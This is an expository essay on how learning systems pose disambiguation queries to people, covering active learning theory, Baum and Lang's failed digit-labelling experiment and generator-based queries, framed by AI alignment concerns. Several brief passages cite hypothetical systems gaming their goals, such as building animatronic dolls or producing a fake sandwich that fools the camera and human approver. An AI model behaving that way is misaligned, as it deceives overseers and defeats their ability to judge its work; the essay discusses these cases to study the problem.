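# Whether people can answer machine-generated disambiguation queries

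## What a disambiguation query is and how a person can fail to answer it

A disambiguation query is a question that a learning system asks a person because the system's remaining candidate rules give different answers to it. Such questions are needed when a system learns from examples instead of written instructions, because several rules usually fit the examples equally well but give different answers for some new case. The system can find or make up such a case and ask the person who gave the examples which answer is right, but this works only if the person can answer.

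Suppose a household robot learns to tidy by watching its owner. So far, the owner has removed only rubbish that was lying on the floor. Both "remove rubbish" and "remove what is on the floor" fit what the robot has seen.

| Case | "Remove rubbish" | "Remove what is on the floor" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper on the floor (already seen) | remove | remove |
| Ring on the floor | leave | remove |
| Wrapper on the table | remove | leave |
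| Ring on the table | leave | leave |

The two rules give different answers for a ring on the floor, and anyone can answer a query about it. The owner wants the ring left alone, so "remove what is on the floor" is wrong. A query about a wrapper on the table would have worked just as well. A query about a ring on the table would not have helped choose between these two rules, since both give the same answer.

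A hypothesis is a candidate rule that fits all the examples seen so far. The version space is the set of all hypotheses consistent with the examples and the answers given so far. The intended rule is the generalization the owner had in mind when giving the examples, if there was one.

Even in this small household, the version space holds more than two rules. "Remove rubbish, but only from the floor" also fits, and so does "remove everything". If being rubbish and being on the floor are the only properties that matter, there are four kinds of case. The examples settle one of them and leave three open, so 2³ = 8 rules fit. Asking about the ring on the floor cuts the eight rules to four, asking about the wrapper on the table cuts the four to two, and asking about the ring on the table leaves one. With five yes-or-no properties instead of two, and still only one kind of case settled, about two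 billion rules fit, but 31 questions are enough to identify the right one if every answer is correct.

### The types of query

The standard vocabulary comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), a theoretical paper on how a learner can identify an unknown concept by asking about it. Angluin treats the concept as a subset of all the things there are, such as the things to be removed. The learner has a list of candidate sets and can query an oracle, which is whoever or whatever answers.

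A membership query, such as the question about the ring, asks whether one particular input belongs to the set. An equivalence query asks whether a hypothesis about the whole set is correct. The oracle replies "yes" or gives a counterexample, meaning an input that belongs to the proposed set or the true one but not both. If the robot proposed "remove what is on the floor", the owner could reply "no, there's my ring". Angluin defines four further types, which ask whether the proposed set lies inside the true one, contains it, has nothing in common with it, or together with it covers every possible input.

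Her own example is poker, where the concept to learn is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query presents two hands, for instance one with a pair of twos and one with a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. Poker suits membership queries very well because any legal deal the learner constructs is a readable pair of hands. The rules of the game also determine the answer, even if nobody has ever seen those ten cards together, whereas the robot's owner has no such rules to consult.

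Angluin doubted that a human expert could reliably answer equivalence queries. She suggested instead drawing cases at random, having the expert classify them, and accepting the hypothesis if it agrees with the expert every time. If a hypothesis is wrong on a fraction ε of the cases that naturally occur, it passes q such tests with probability (1 − ε)^q. A rule that is wrong on one case in twenty has less than a 5% chance of passing sixty tests. But a rule that is wrong on one case in a thousand passes them 94% of the time, and rings on floors are rare. Random testing protects the owner from frequent mistakes but does little about rare, expensive ones, so there is good reason to search for cases like the ring deliberately.

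Membership queries worried her less. Asking an expert to classify cases generated by the learner seemed reasonable to her, but she foresaw difficulty in generating those cases. With possible tumours, for example, a system might have trouble producing a simulated X-ray with exactly the features the query was about.

Where the input comes from makes a big difference to the person answering. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reviews research on learners that choose their own training data. In query synthesis the learner constructs the input, while in pool-based active learning it selects the input from a stock of real unlabelled examples. The robot could render an artificial picture of a ring on a carpet, or it could search the photographs it has already taken of the house for one that shows something valuable on the floor. Rendering always produces a picture, but people may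 not be able to read it, as happened when a neural network composed handwritten characters for human labelling. Searching the photographs avoids that problem because they show real scenes, but they may not include a case on which the rules disagree.

A classifier can learn more from the same number of labels if it chooses which points to have labeled. In one of Settles's demonstrations, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points out of 400 reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 points of its own choosing reached 0.9. In another, which sorted baseball from hockey messages, accuracy after 30 labels was 0.73 with random selection and 0.81 when the classifier chose. Both demonstrations measured how useful the labels were. The correct classes were known beforehand, so nobody had to decide a difficult case. Settles also describes a laboratory robot that composed its own yeast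 experiments, at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones. The oracle there was a yeast culture, which either grew or did not. A strange growth medium is no harder for yeast to "label" than an ordinary one, but we can't assume that people find strange queries as easy to answer as ordinary ones.

### Why alignment researchers want such questions

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend. If a system learns its goals from examples, ambiguity in the examples makes its goals ambiguous. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a training set that rates scenes of happy people highly and scenes of pointless suffering poorly. The simplest generalization might be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a capable system could satisfy that goal by building cheap animatronic dolls. The people assembling the data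 could easily fail to include a doll with a low rating, because the point is too obvious to occur to them. Soares concluded that a safe learner has to identify the dimensions its data don't cover and query its operators about them.

He also saw that the system might choose its questions badly, even though the programmers could answer any of them. In his example, it spends a week on questions about wind patterns and another on differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether the happy figures need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

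Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list this as the first of eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and call it inductive ambiguity identification. They ask how to train a system to detect when its training data leave the classification of a case badly under-determined, and to notify people when that happens. The system should query the user only when it has to. They want very strong guarantees, such as that the system will make no significant mistakes after some period, because a single error could do great harm in the settings they have in mind.

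Taylor and colleagues give the example of a neural network that the US army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. They call the story a parable, which fits, because its details change between tellings. In Soares's version the sunny photographs show empty woods and the cloudy ones show hidden tanks, while *inductive ambiguity*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, has the tanks in the sun. Taylor and colleagues add a better-attested case, which the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to identify bugs on microscope slides very accurately by the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day the slide was prepared.

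An active learner would handle the tanks as the robot handles the ring. It would treat both "American tank" and "dark picture" as possible rules, then synthesize an image of an American tank on a sunny day or find one in a large collection, which Taylor and colleagues think is more realistic. When the user labels the image as American, the learner can reject the brightness rule.

They also discuss a more cautious scheme called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows". The learner receives cases one at a time instead of constructing them, and it classifies a case only if all its remaining hypotheses approximately agree on the answer. Otherwise it outputs the symbol ⊥, and a human supplies the label. If these labels are free of error, each one eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 times. A KWIK robot would never throw away a ring on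 a guess. This guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct, and efficient methods exist only for simple families of hypotheses.

The human must also be able to supply a label, a condition the survey gives much less attention. In its account of ambiguity identification, the user recognizes the sunny tank and labels it, and under KWIK a human "can provide the correct label". The survey does allow that people might need more transparent hypotheses to work efficiently with a learner that requests counterexamples. It mentions the difficulty of labelling most directly in a parenthesis in another section, on training classifiers to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. That training requires correct labels for many "weird" examples, "which humans may find difficult to judge correctly". The survey also discusses overseers who cannot assess what a system has done and systems whose strategies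 fool the people judging them, but it treats these as separate problems and does not connect either to labelling ambiguous cases. This is understandable in a survey of open problems, but a learner that seeks out the cases on which its hypotheses disagree will tend to arrive at the weird ones.

### Four ways to fail

A query is answerable when the person can tell what the case is, has a view on it, and gives the same answer when asked again. A query can fail any of these conditions, or meet all three and still mislead the learner. Distinguishing these failures is useful because they call for different remedies.

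Suppose the robot needs to find out whether to remove wrappers from tables, and it renders a picture of one that comes out as a grey smear on a brown surface. The owner has a settled rule, that rubbish goes wherever it is, but cannot tell what the object is and answers "leave it" to be safe. Because the robot built the picture to show a wrapper, it treats the answer as being about wrappers. It rejects "remove rubbish", the rule the owner intended, and keeps "remove rubbish, but only from the floor", even though the owner said nothing false about the rule. The page *inductive ambiguity* describes the same failure in the tank example. A learner that has settled on brightness shows its user meaningless fields of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user cannot interpret them and marks them all "not tanks", so the learner concludes that a tank picture has to be quite sunny. The page suggests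 that a better query would have been closer to "Which of these possible categories did you mean?"

The robot might also find a small sculpture on the floor, made by a friend of the owner from bottle tops, wire and sweet wrappers, and ask whether it is rubbish. The owner knows exactly what the object is, and in one sense every part of it is rubbish. But the owner has only ever applied the word to things nobody wanted, and may never have decided whether it covers discarded material that somebody has made into something. In that case there is no earlier decision to report. Pressed for an answer, most people will give one, and the robot will record a choice made on the spot as though it had always been part of the rule. Soares raises a related difficulty when he asks how a system could learn from operators with poor introspective access to their own goals. Those operators may have a view that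 they cannot access, whereas the owner may have none. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside.

A person can also answer the same query inconsistently. An owner might say on Monday to remove a week-old newspaper by the sofa and on Thursday to leave it, though neither the newspaper nor the owner's plans for it have changed. If a learner treats every answer as final, two contradictory answers about the same case empty the version space, and a single wrong answer can permanently delete the intended rule. If each answer to the three questions meant to settle the eight rules is right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the intended rule survives all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. Inconsistent answers may come from not having a view, but people with firm opinions also misread questions and press the wrong button. Someone without a view can still be consistent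 about the sculpture by saying "leave it" to everything doubtful.

The last case is a used battery pack on the floor. The owner recognizes it, considers it rubbish, and says "remove it", but does not know that the robot compacts whatever it removes or that a crushed battery can catch fire. This query is answerable by the definition above. The answer is also persistent, meaning that it stays the same however often the query is repeated, so asking again only makes it look more trustworthy. Taylor and colleagues describe a version in which the system itself causes the misunderstanding. People train a system to put food in a room, and it finds a way to produce an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the human are. The human sincerely but wrongly approves, and the training data cannot distinguish this strategy from providing food.

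Standard formalisms tend to blur these differences. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the write-up of a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains KWIK learning using a classifier of cat pictures. Each picture has a true value between 0 and 1, the probability that a human would label it a cat, and the learner receives a label decided by a weighted coin flip with that probability. This allows for noise, which is better than assuming perfect answers. But the smear, the sculpture and the newspaper could all have a true value of one half, and a learner that reported one half for each of them would count as successful. The battery would get a value close to 1, the same as a wrapper on the floor.

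## Constructing inputs that split the hypotheses, and the digit experiment that failed

A learner gets the most out of a yes-or-no question when half of its hypotheses predict "yes" and half predict "no", because either answer then eliminates half of them. The three questions that settled the robot's eight tidying rules all worked this way. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, argued for choosing questions by information gain, which is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty over the hypotheses, measured in bits. If the hypotheses are equally likely and a fraction p of them predicts "yes", the gain is

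−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An even split gives exactly 1 bit. If a quarter of the hypotheses predict "yes", the gain is 0.81 bits. If one in a hundred does, it is 0.08 bits, and if they all agree, it is zero.

Randomly encountered cases seldom split the hypotheses evenly once the learner has ruled some out. Suppose the owner wants newspapers removed when they reach a certain age, which could be anything from 1 to 32 days. A robot that can ask about a newspaper of any age starts with 16 days, continues with 8 or 24, and finds the limit after five questions. A robot that asks about whatever newspaper is lying around will mostly ask about ones it could already have judged correctly. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) points out that the chance that a random case reduces the learner's uncertainty equals the share of cases on which its remaining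 hypotheses disagree. This share shrinks as the learner improves. *Information, prediction, and query by committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues) shows that, for a single limit on a continuous scale, the error falls like 1/m after m random cases and like 2^−m after m halving questions. Twenty questions therefore cut the error about a millionfold if each one halves the remaining range, and roughly twentyfold if the cases are random.

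When there is a single limit to find, a pool of real cases does almost as well as constructed ones, since something in the pool usually lies near the midpoint. With two measurements, a pool can do far worse. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares pools with query synthesis on two-dimensional halfspaces, rules that draw a straight line across a plane and answer "yes" on one side of it. The number of labels a learner needs to bring its error down to ε, whatever the data distribution, grows in proportion to 1/ε with a pool but only to ln(1/ε) with synthesis. Going from one mistake in a hundred to one in ten thousand therefore takes a hundred times as many labels from a pool, but only twice as many if the learner constructs its inputs.

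Their geometrical explanation uses 1,024 real cases arranged on a circle, exactly one of which is positive. For each case, a straight line separates it from all the others, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. A learner that can ask only about these real cases eliminates one hypothesis with each "no", so it may need as many as 1,023 answers. A constructed point well outside the circle lies on the positive side of roughly half the lines, so one answer about it eliminates roughly half the hypotheses, and about ten such answers are enough.

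The useful points in this example are all off the circle, where no real case exists, so the whole advantage over the pool comes from asking about inputs unlike any that occur. Wang and Dughmi assume an oracle that labels every point correctly. They acknowledge that synthesized queries have a reputation for being unnatural or hard to interpret, but study them to find the limits of what questions can achieve. Even with a perfect oracle, synthesis does not always help. If the rule is "yes inside some interval and no everywhere else", the interval may be tiny and lie anywhere, so the learner finds out very little about the rest of the line from a "no" at one point. The learner then needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, with or without synthesis.

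### Baum's bisection algorithm

Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute designed an algorithm that trains a neural network by constructing inputs and asking for their labels. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), he expected such labels to be available for most problems of interest, for example "by appeal to a human expert".

The networks have a layer of hidden units, each of which divides the space of possible inputs along a hyperplane. This is a line for inputs of two numbers, a plane for inputs of three, and the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions. Each unit outputs 1 or 0 depending on which side the input falls, and a final unit combines these outputs into a yes or a no. Finding suitable hyperplanes from examples alone is NP-hard even for two hidden units, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Queries allow the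 learner to find the hyperplanes one at a time.

Baum and Lang describe the procedure in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The learner starts with the straight segment between a positive and a negative example. Since the labels at the two ends differ, at least one hyperplane must cross the segment. The learner queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats the process on that half.

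If the segment has length L, the stretch that remains after k answers has length L/2^k. The latest query is one end of this stretch, so it is at most L/2^k from a point where the label changes. For pictures, the midpoint is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two images. The last column below gives the most that any pixel can differ between the two ends of the remaining stretch, on a grey scale from 0 to 255.

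| Answers so far (k) | Maximum distance of latest query from the boundary, as a share of L | Maximum difference in any pixel between the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 127.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 15.9 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.0002 |

After eight answers about a segment that runs from a 5 to a 7, the learner has one picture labeled "5" and another labeled "7" that differ by less than one shade of grey at every pixel, so they would look identical to a person.

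If an input consists of n numbers, the learner needs n points on the hyperplane, which give it n equations for the hidden unit's n unknown weights. It finds the other n − 1 points by moving a short distance in various directions from the point it already has and searching its way back to the boundary. For a picture of 16 by 16 pixels, n is 256, so at ten questions per point, a single hidden unit would take more than 2,500 questions, nearly all about inputs close to the boundary. The learner repeats the procedure with other pairs of examples to find other hidden units, then calculates how the final unit should combine them.

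Baum proved that this works in a reasonable time for networks with up to four hidden units. There is no such guarantee for larger networks, because several hyperplanes may cross the same segment and the search could keep finding some of them and missing others. Baum and Lang therefore tested whether the learner could reconstruct larger, randomly generated networks, with a computer program as the oracle. For two targets, one with 50 hidden units and inputs of 100 numbers and one with 30 hidden units and inputs of 200 numbers, query learning reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Backpropagation, the standard method of training from examples, was stuck at about 90% accuracy on its own training data after 150 hours. In each of five trials with 200 hidden units, the search found at least 197 of them.

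They also tried parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For strings of 200 bits, the network needs 200 hyperplanes, one for each step in the count. After searching between 30,000 pairs of random strings, the learner had found only 46 of these hyperplanes, yet it classified 99.7% of new strings correctly after about half an hour of computing. The 46 were those for counts near 100, and the learner could do without the rest because more than 99% of random 200-bit strings contain between 80 and 120 ones.

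In the parity experiment, the midpoint between two strings of bits usually contains halves, and parity is not defined for a string such as 1, ½, 0, ½. Baum and Lang extended the definition to fractions, using the formula of a known network that computes parity. Similarly, for a task that required the network to separate two interleaved spirals of dots, they had to choose a label for every point between the dots. These choices are harmless when the oracle is a program, because the programmer can write the answer in. The correct label for an image that averages a 5 and a 7 is also undefined, but human oracles have no formula to supply one.

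### People and handwritten digits

Lang and Baum later replaced the computed oracle with people, who had to label images of handwritten digits. They reported in 1992 that query learning can work poorly with a human oracle. Three later accounts give different descriptions of what went wrong.

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) write in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the questions were too difficult for people to answer reliably. A typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people gave "very inconsistent responses". Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, attribute the poor results to images that people sometimes could not recognize, and reprint some of them. Settles writes that many of the images contained no recognizable symbols, only hybrid characters with no natural meaning. None of these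 accounts gives the number of people or the rate at which they disagreed, so there is much better evidence that the experiment failed than of how badly it failed.

Unrecognizable images and inconsistent answers are separate failures. Someone who sees grey static may answer "7" every time without recognizing a digit. Someone else may clearly see a hybrid of a 5 and a 7, with the flat top that both digits share and a slightly bent lower half, but call it a 5 in the morning and a 7 in the afternoon. A test that only checks whether people repeat their answers would accept the static and reject the hybrid.

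Averaging pixels is a crude way to make a digit, and a generator that produces realistic pen strokes could remove the static. It would help much less with the hybrids, because bisection would still produce characters between a 5 and a 7, where the label changes. Angluin and colleagues cite cognitive psychology research that found people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept's boundary lies. On this view, Lang and Baum's participants behaved normally, and the algorithm required a precise boundary that people don't have. Angluin had been less worried about such questions in 1988, but the digit experiment led her and her colleagues to study queries that a person may answer with "I don't know".

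The amount of damage done by inconsistent answers near the boundary may seem surprising. A mistake early in the search is serious because the learner discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it. But if people contradict themselves only within a narrow band around the boundary, the search still ends somewhere in that band, and a small error in one point seems tolerable.

The learner has to draw a hyperplane through many such points, and Baum's method places them close together, which magnifies errors in locating them. Suppose the boundary is a level line in two dimensions. The learner locates two points on it that are 1 unit apart, and inconsistent answers push one up by 0.01 and the other down by 0.01. The line through them tilts by about one degree. If the points are only 0.02 apart, the same errors tilt it by 45 degrees. The accounts of the experiment do not identify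 this as the cause, but it shows how a procedure that works well with exact answers can break down when the answers are slightly inconsistent. Spacing the points more widely would reduce the tilt, but the learner would still need hundreds of answers from the region where people are least reliable.

The experiment tested one algorithm on one task, so it doesn't show that people can't answer constructed queries in general. People can still easily judge Angluin's constructed poker hands, but poker has no equivalent of a character halfway between a 5 and a 7.

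### When informative questions don't reduce mistakes

Constructed queries have another defect, even when the oracle is never wrong. Freund and colleagues demonstrated it with the high-low game, in which the learner guesses at a hidden number between 0 and 1 and hears whether each guess is too high or too low. This is the newspaper problem on a continuous scale. Each midpoint query yields 1 bit and halves the interval that can contain the number. The prediction error is the chance that a hypothesis picked at random from the version space misjudges a random case. It equals one third of the interval's length, so each bit of information halves the error.

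In the two-dimensional version there are two hidden numbers. The robot might need one age limit for newspapers and another for leftovers in the fridge, with each making up half of all cases. The version space is now a rectangle, with one side for the remaining uncertainty about each limit. If the sides have lengths a and b, the prediction error is (a + b)/6. Each midpoint question about newspapers halves a and yields 1 bit, but if the robot asks only about newspapers, b stays at 1 and the error can never fall below one sixth.

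| Questions asked (bits gained) | Error if all are about newspapers | Error if they alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 17% |
| 10 | 17% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 17% | 0.03% |

Information gain alone gives a learner no basis for preferring to alternate, since both sequences yield the maximum gain at every step. This is a mathematical version of the system Soares imagined, which spends a week asking about wind patterns. Its questions reduce its uncertainty, but mostly about things that have little to do with the cases it will face.

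Alternating works here only because newspapers and leftovers are equally common. If leftovers made up one case in a thousand, most questions should be about newspapers, but a learner that constructs all its own inputs can't find out how common each is. Freund and colleagues cite a more general result from 1990, in which Eisenberg and Rivest showed that constructed membership queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires a rule that is very likely to be nearly right on cases from an unknown distribution. The learner needs random examples to find out what future cases will look like, because constructed queries provide only labels.

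This does not contradict Wang and Dughmi's exponential gain, because they give their learner random unlabelled cases and count only the labels. They note that the learner needs some access of this kind, since otherwise the natural cases might all lie in regions it never queried. A learner that designs its own questions therefore still needs real data to determine which errors matter.

### Query by committee and the move to real examples

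Freund and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing unlabelled cases at random from those that occur naturally, instead of constructing inputs. Their learner picks two hypotheses at random from its version space and asks the person for the label if the two disagree. Otherwise it discards the case and draws another. This is the two-member form of query by committee, which Seung and colleagues had introduced with committees of any even size. In the original version, the learner looks for an input that half of the members label positive and half negative. A vote among randomly chosen members is a practical estimate of how an input divides the version space, which nobody can calculate exactly for most models.

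If a fraction p of the hypotheses predicts "yes" for some case, two random hypotheses disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an even split and 2% for a split of one in a hundred, so the filter favours informative cases but also accepts less even splits. In the high-low game it gains 0.84 bits per query on average, whatever the number of dimensions. Bisection gains 1 bit, but the error now falls exponentially with the number of queries. The cases come from the natural distribution. Once a robot using this filter knew the newspaper limit well, two random hypotheses would rarely disagree about a newspaper, so nearly all its questions would be about leftovers.

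Freund and colleagues proved that the same happens whenever the average information gain per query stays above a fixed amount. From the learner's point of view, the true rule is one more random draw from the version space, so the chance that two randomly drawn members disagree about a case equals the expected prediction error. The total information in the labels of m random cases grows only with the logarithm of m. If every query supplies at least a fixed amount, queries must therefore become exponentially rare among the cases, and so must disagreements and errors. They showed that linear rules meet this condition, with at least 0.67 bits per query, provided the cases are spread smoothly across the positions where the boundary could be. Wang and Dughmi found pools so much weaker because they require a guarantee for every distribution, including awkward ones like the circle of points.

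Cohn and colleagues had developed a similar method called selective sampling. The learner identifies its region of uncertainty, which is the set of inputs on which at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, and queries only real cases inside it. They had speech recognition in mind, where recordings are plentiful but laborious to label. They also found that a single network's uncertainty is a poor guide to this region. In one demonstration, the true concept consisted of two separate areas, and the initial examples missed one. The network confidently classified that whole area as negative, and after ten rounds of querying inputs it was uncertain about, it had still not queried any there. They instead trained two networks to fit the same examples, one labelling as much as possible positive and the other as little as possible, and queried inputs where the two disagreed.

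Settles presents the move to real examples as a response to unreadable queries like those in the digit experiment. That can't be the only reason, because Cohn and colleagues published a first version of selective sampling in 1990, two years before Lang and Baum reported their result. Cohn's group said they were concerned that a learner choosing points freely might assume a distribution very different from the real one. Real examples help with both problems, which probably explains some of their popularity.

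Seung and colleagues noted that the time needed to find a query by searching through cases grows in inverse proportion to the learner's error. A learner that is wrong on one case in a thousand has to go through about a thousand cases to find one on which two hypotheses disagree. Alignment researchers want disambiguation queries for rare, serious mistakes, which take the longest to find this way. Seung and colleagues thought that constructing queries directly might be faster.

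A learner that queries only real examples still ends up near the boundary. The analysis by Freund and colleagues implies that once the version space is small, the remaining hypotheses disagree only on cases close to the true decision boundary. They assumed that one of the hypotheses is exactly right and that the oracle makes no mistakes near the boundary, and they called these their main unrealistic assumptions. If the filter were applied to scanned envelopes, it would never show anyone a pixel average of two digits, but it would eventually select real scrawls that could be either a 5 or a 7, and people may well contradict themselves about those too.

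## Keeping generated inputs close to real data

A learner that constructs its own questions can score each candidate on realism as well as on how well it splits the hypotheses. It searches for the input x that maximizes

disagreement(x) + λ log p(x).

Here disagreement(x) measures how much the remaining hypotheses differ about x, and p(x) comes from a generative model, which learns from real data to produce new examples like them. Some generative models can also estimate the density of any input, which is roughly how common such inputs are in the data. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much disagreement the learner will give up for a more typical input. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses an objective of this form. Other methods have no explicit λ and instead restrict the search space.

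Suppose the household robot can ask about three pictures. A grey smear splits its current rules evenly, a ring on the floor splits them less evenly, and a wrapper on the floor doesn't split them at all. With invented values for disagreement and log density, the scores are:

| Candidate | Disagreement | log p | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey smear | 1.0 | −60 | **0.940** | 0.40 | −5.0 |
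| Ring on the floor | 0.6 | −12 | 0.588 | **0.48** | −0.6 |
| Wrapper on the floor | 0 | −5 | −0.005 | −0.05 | **−0.5** |

At λ = 0.001 the robot asks about the smear, which the owner can't read. At 0.01 it asks about the ring. At 0.1 it asks about the wrapper, which wastes the owner's time because every rule already predicts the answer. The robot chooses the ring only when λ is between about 0.008 and 0.086.

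A designer can't reuse a good value of λ on a different problem, because log densities depend on the size of the input. Reddy and colleagues average disagreement over the steps of a behaviour but sum the log density, so with the same λ, realism counts about ten times as much when the behaviour is ten times as long. A designer can avoid the useless question about the wrapper by setting a minimum disagreement, say 0.5, and choosing the most probable input that reaches it. This rule picks the ring without using λ, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

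### Small changes to real examples

The simplest way to keep a generated input realistic is to change a real example very little. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade proposed this in 2013 as "local membership queries". They describe each input by a set of yes-or-no properties and call a query q-local if it differs from some training example in at most q of them. They hoped that inputs similar to natural ones would look natural to people.

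The robot's first questions were of this kind. The owner had removed a wrapper from the floor. A ring on the floor and a wrapper on the table each differ from that wrapper in one property, so both are 1-local. A ring on the table differs in both properties, so it is 2-local.

*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (Bary-Weisberg, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) shows that even 1-local queries can be powerful. It considers rules made up of alternative conditions, such as "remove it if it is rubbish, or if it is food past its date". The learner takes an example to which the answer was "yes", flips one property at a time, and asks again after each flip. If the answer changes, the property belongs to the condition that the example met. For example, an owner who wants a wrapper removed from the floor would leave a ring there, so being rubbish matters. The owner would still remove the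 wrapper if it were on a table, so being on the floor doesn't matter. This method works if the data contain enough clear examples, which meet only one condition and can't be made to meet only a different one by changing a single property. Without queries, the same problem is at least as hard as learning decision trees, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

Bary-Weisberg and colleagues' negative results cover many more kinds of rule. In one proof, they write each property 2q + 1 times and make the rule depend on the majority of the copies. When q = 1, each property has three copies, and flipping one never changes the majority. Every 1-local query therefore gets the same answer as the example it came from, which the learner already had. They used this construction to show that q-local queries, for any fixed q, do not make decision trees efficiently learnable if they weren't already.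 For some other kinds of rule, including general lists of alternative conditions, even changing n^0.99 of the n properties (about 933 out of a thousand) doesn't help.

These theorems allow the data to have any distribution, including very awkward ones. Awasthi and colleagues got better results by assuming that similar inputs are about equally common. But photographs resemble the awkward distributions because they contain the same information many times over. If the robot changes ten pixels in a photograph of a ring, the owner still sees a ring and gives the answer the robot expected, so a query very close to a real example can be easy to read and still teach the learner nothing.

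This line of work also has a practical difficulty, raised in *Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018). Learners usually operate on a list of features computed from the input, and a person can't label a list of features. A common representation of text records only which words occur, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" are identical to the learner. If the learner constructs the set "man, dog, cat", there may be no sensible sentence to show a person.

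Zarecki and Markovitch therefore edited sentences directly. Their program replaces a verb, noun or adjective with one of the ten words closest to it in use, and keeps only replacements that preserve the sentence's grammatical structure. In "I want to pet this cat", it could replace "cat" with "dog" but not with "book". The program then chains several replacements and searches for sentences the classifier is uncertain about.

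They tried this on five tasks, including detecting hate speech and classifying opinions as positive or negative, starting with only ten labeled sentences for each. The classifiers improved with more edited sentences, and on some tasks did about as well as classifiers given real sentences. The guided search also changed the correct label, as judged by the oracle, more often than random editing did. Small edits that change the label are useful because they show which words matter.

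However, the oracle that labeled these sentences was a classifier, not a person. It was trained on the whole dataset and agreed with the true labels of real sentences 86% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. Because a classifier labels any input, even nonsense, the experiment could not show whether people would have understood the edited sentences or agreed about them. It does show that editing can produce useful questions if someone can answer them.

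### Searching inside an image generator

In 2017, researchers used generative adversarial networks for images. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. A second network is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images are hard to tell from real ones. Small changes to the latent code usually change the image gradually.

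Zhu and Bento trained a generator on unlabelled images, then searched its latent codes for an image close to the classifier's decision boundary. The search can change the shape or slant of a stroke but can't set pixels individually, so it is much less likely to produce static than the pixel averages of the original digit experiment. The generator supplies no explicit density, so realism comes from limiting the search to images it can produce.

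Zhu and Bento returned to the task of telling a 5 from a 7, this time with people labeling the generated images. On test digits from a different collection, the classifier that learned from these images reached 76% accuracy with 250 training images, while one trained on 250 real images reached 68% and one trained on all 11,000 reached 70%. When the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits, its accuracy began to fall after about 100 images. Zhu and Bento suspected that the generator kept producing near-copies of the same borderline digit. In the test on the other collection, adding a round of randomly chosen real images after every five rounds of generated ones worked better than either method alone.

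Animals were much harder. Zhu and Bento considered training a classifier on cat-like dogs and dog-like cats, but their labelers could not confidently identify most of the generated animals. They switched to cars and horses, whose outlines are easier to recognize. Some images still represented neither, and they told the labelers to label only what they could distinguish. This was sensible, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Labelers probably skipped many of the images closest to the boundary, and Zhu and Bento don't report how many images were skipped.

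These results show what generators could do in 2017. Current generators draw convincing cats and dogs, so the same labelers would have little trouble recognizing an animal. They might still have trouble labeling a convincing picture of an animal halfway between the two.

In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) used this gradual transition. They showed people a row of images that changed step by step, for example from a 0 into an 8, and asked where the class changed, instead of asking about a single borderline image. The learner draws a straight line through its latent space at right angles to its current decision boundary, generates images at regular intervals along the line, and uses the person's answer as a point on the true boundary.

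This does in one step the search that Baum's algorithm performed by repeated bisection. Bisecting a row of 32 images would take five questions, each about an image shown alone. A person who sees the whole row can compare every borderline image with clear examples on both sides. Being off by an image or two also matters less than giving a wrong answer early in a bisection.

To test whether people could do this, Huijser and van Gemert had ten people annotate the same ten rows for each of three tasks.

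| Task | Rows with no visible change of class (out of 10) | Typical deviation from the average answer, in images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 or 8 in photographs of house numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Shoe or handbag | 5 | 9 |

In 8 of the 30 rows, people saw no change of class, although the learner had drawn each line to cross its estimated boundary between classes. This happened in half of the rows of shoes and handbags, which Huijser and van Gemert attributed to a poorly trained generator. People agreed very closely on the house numbers, so they can answer this kind of question consistently when the images are good and the change is abrupt.

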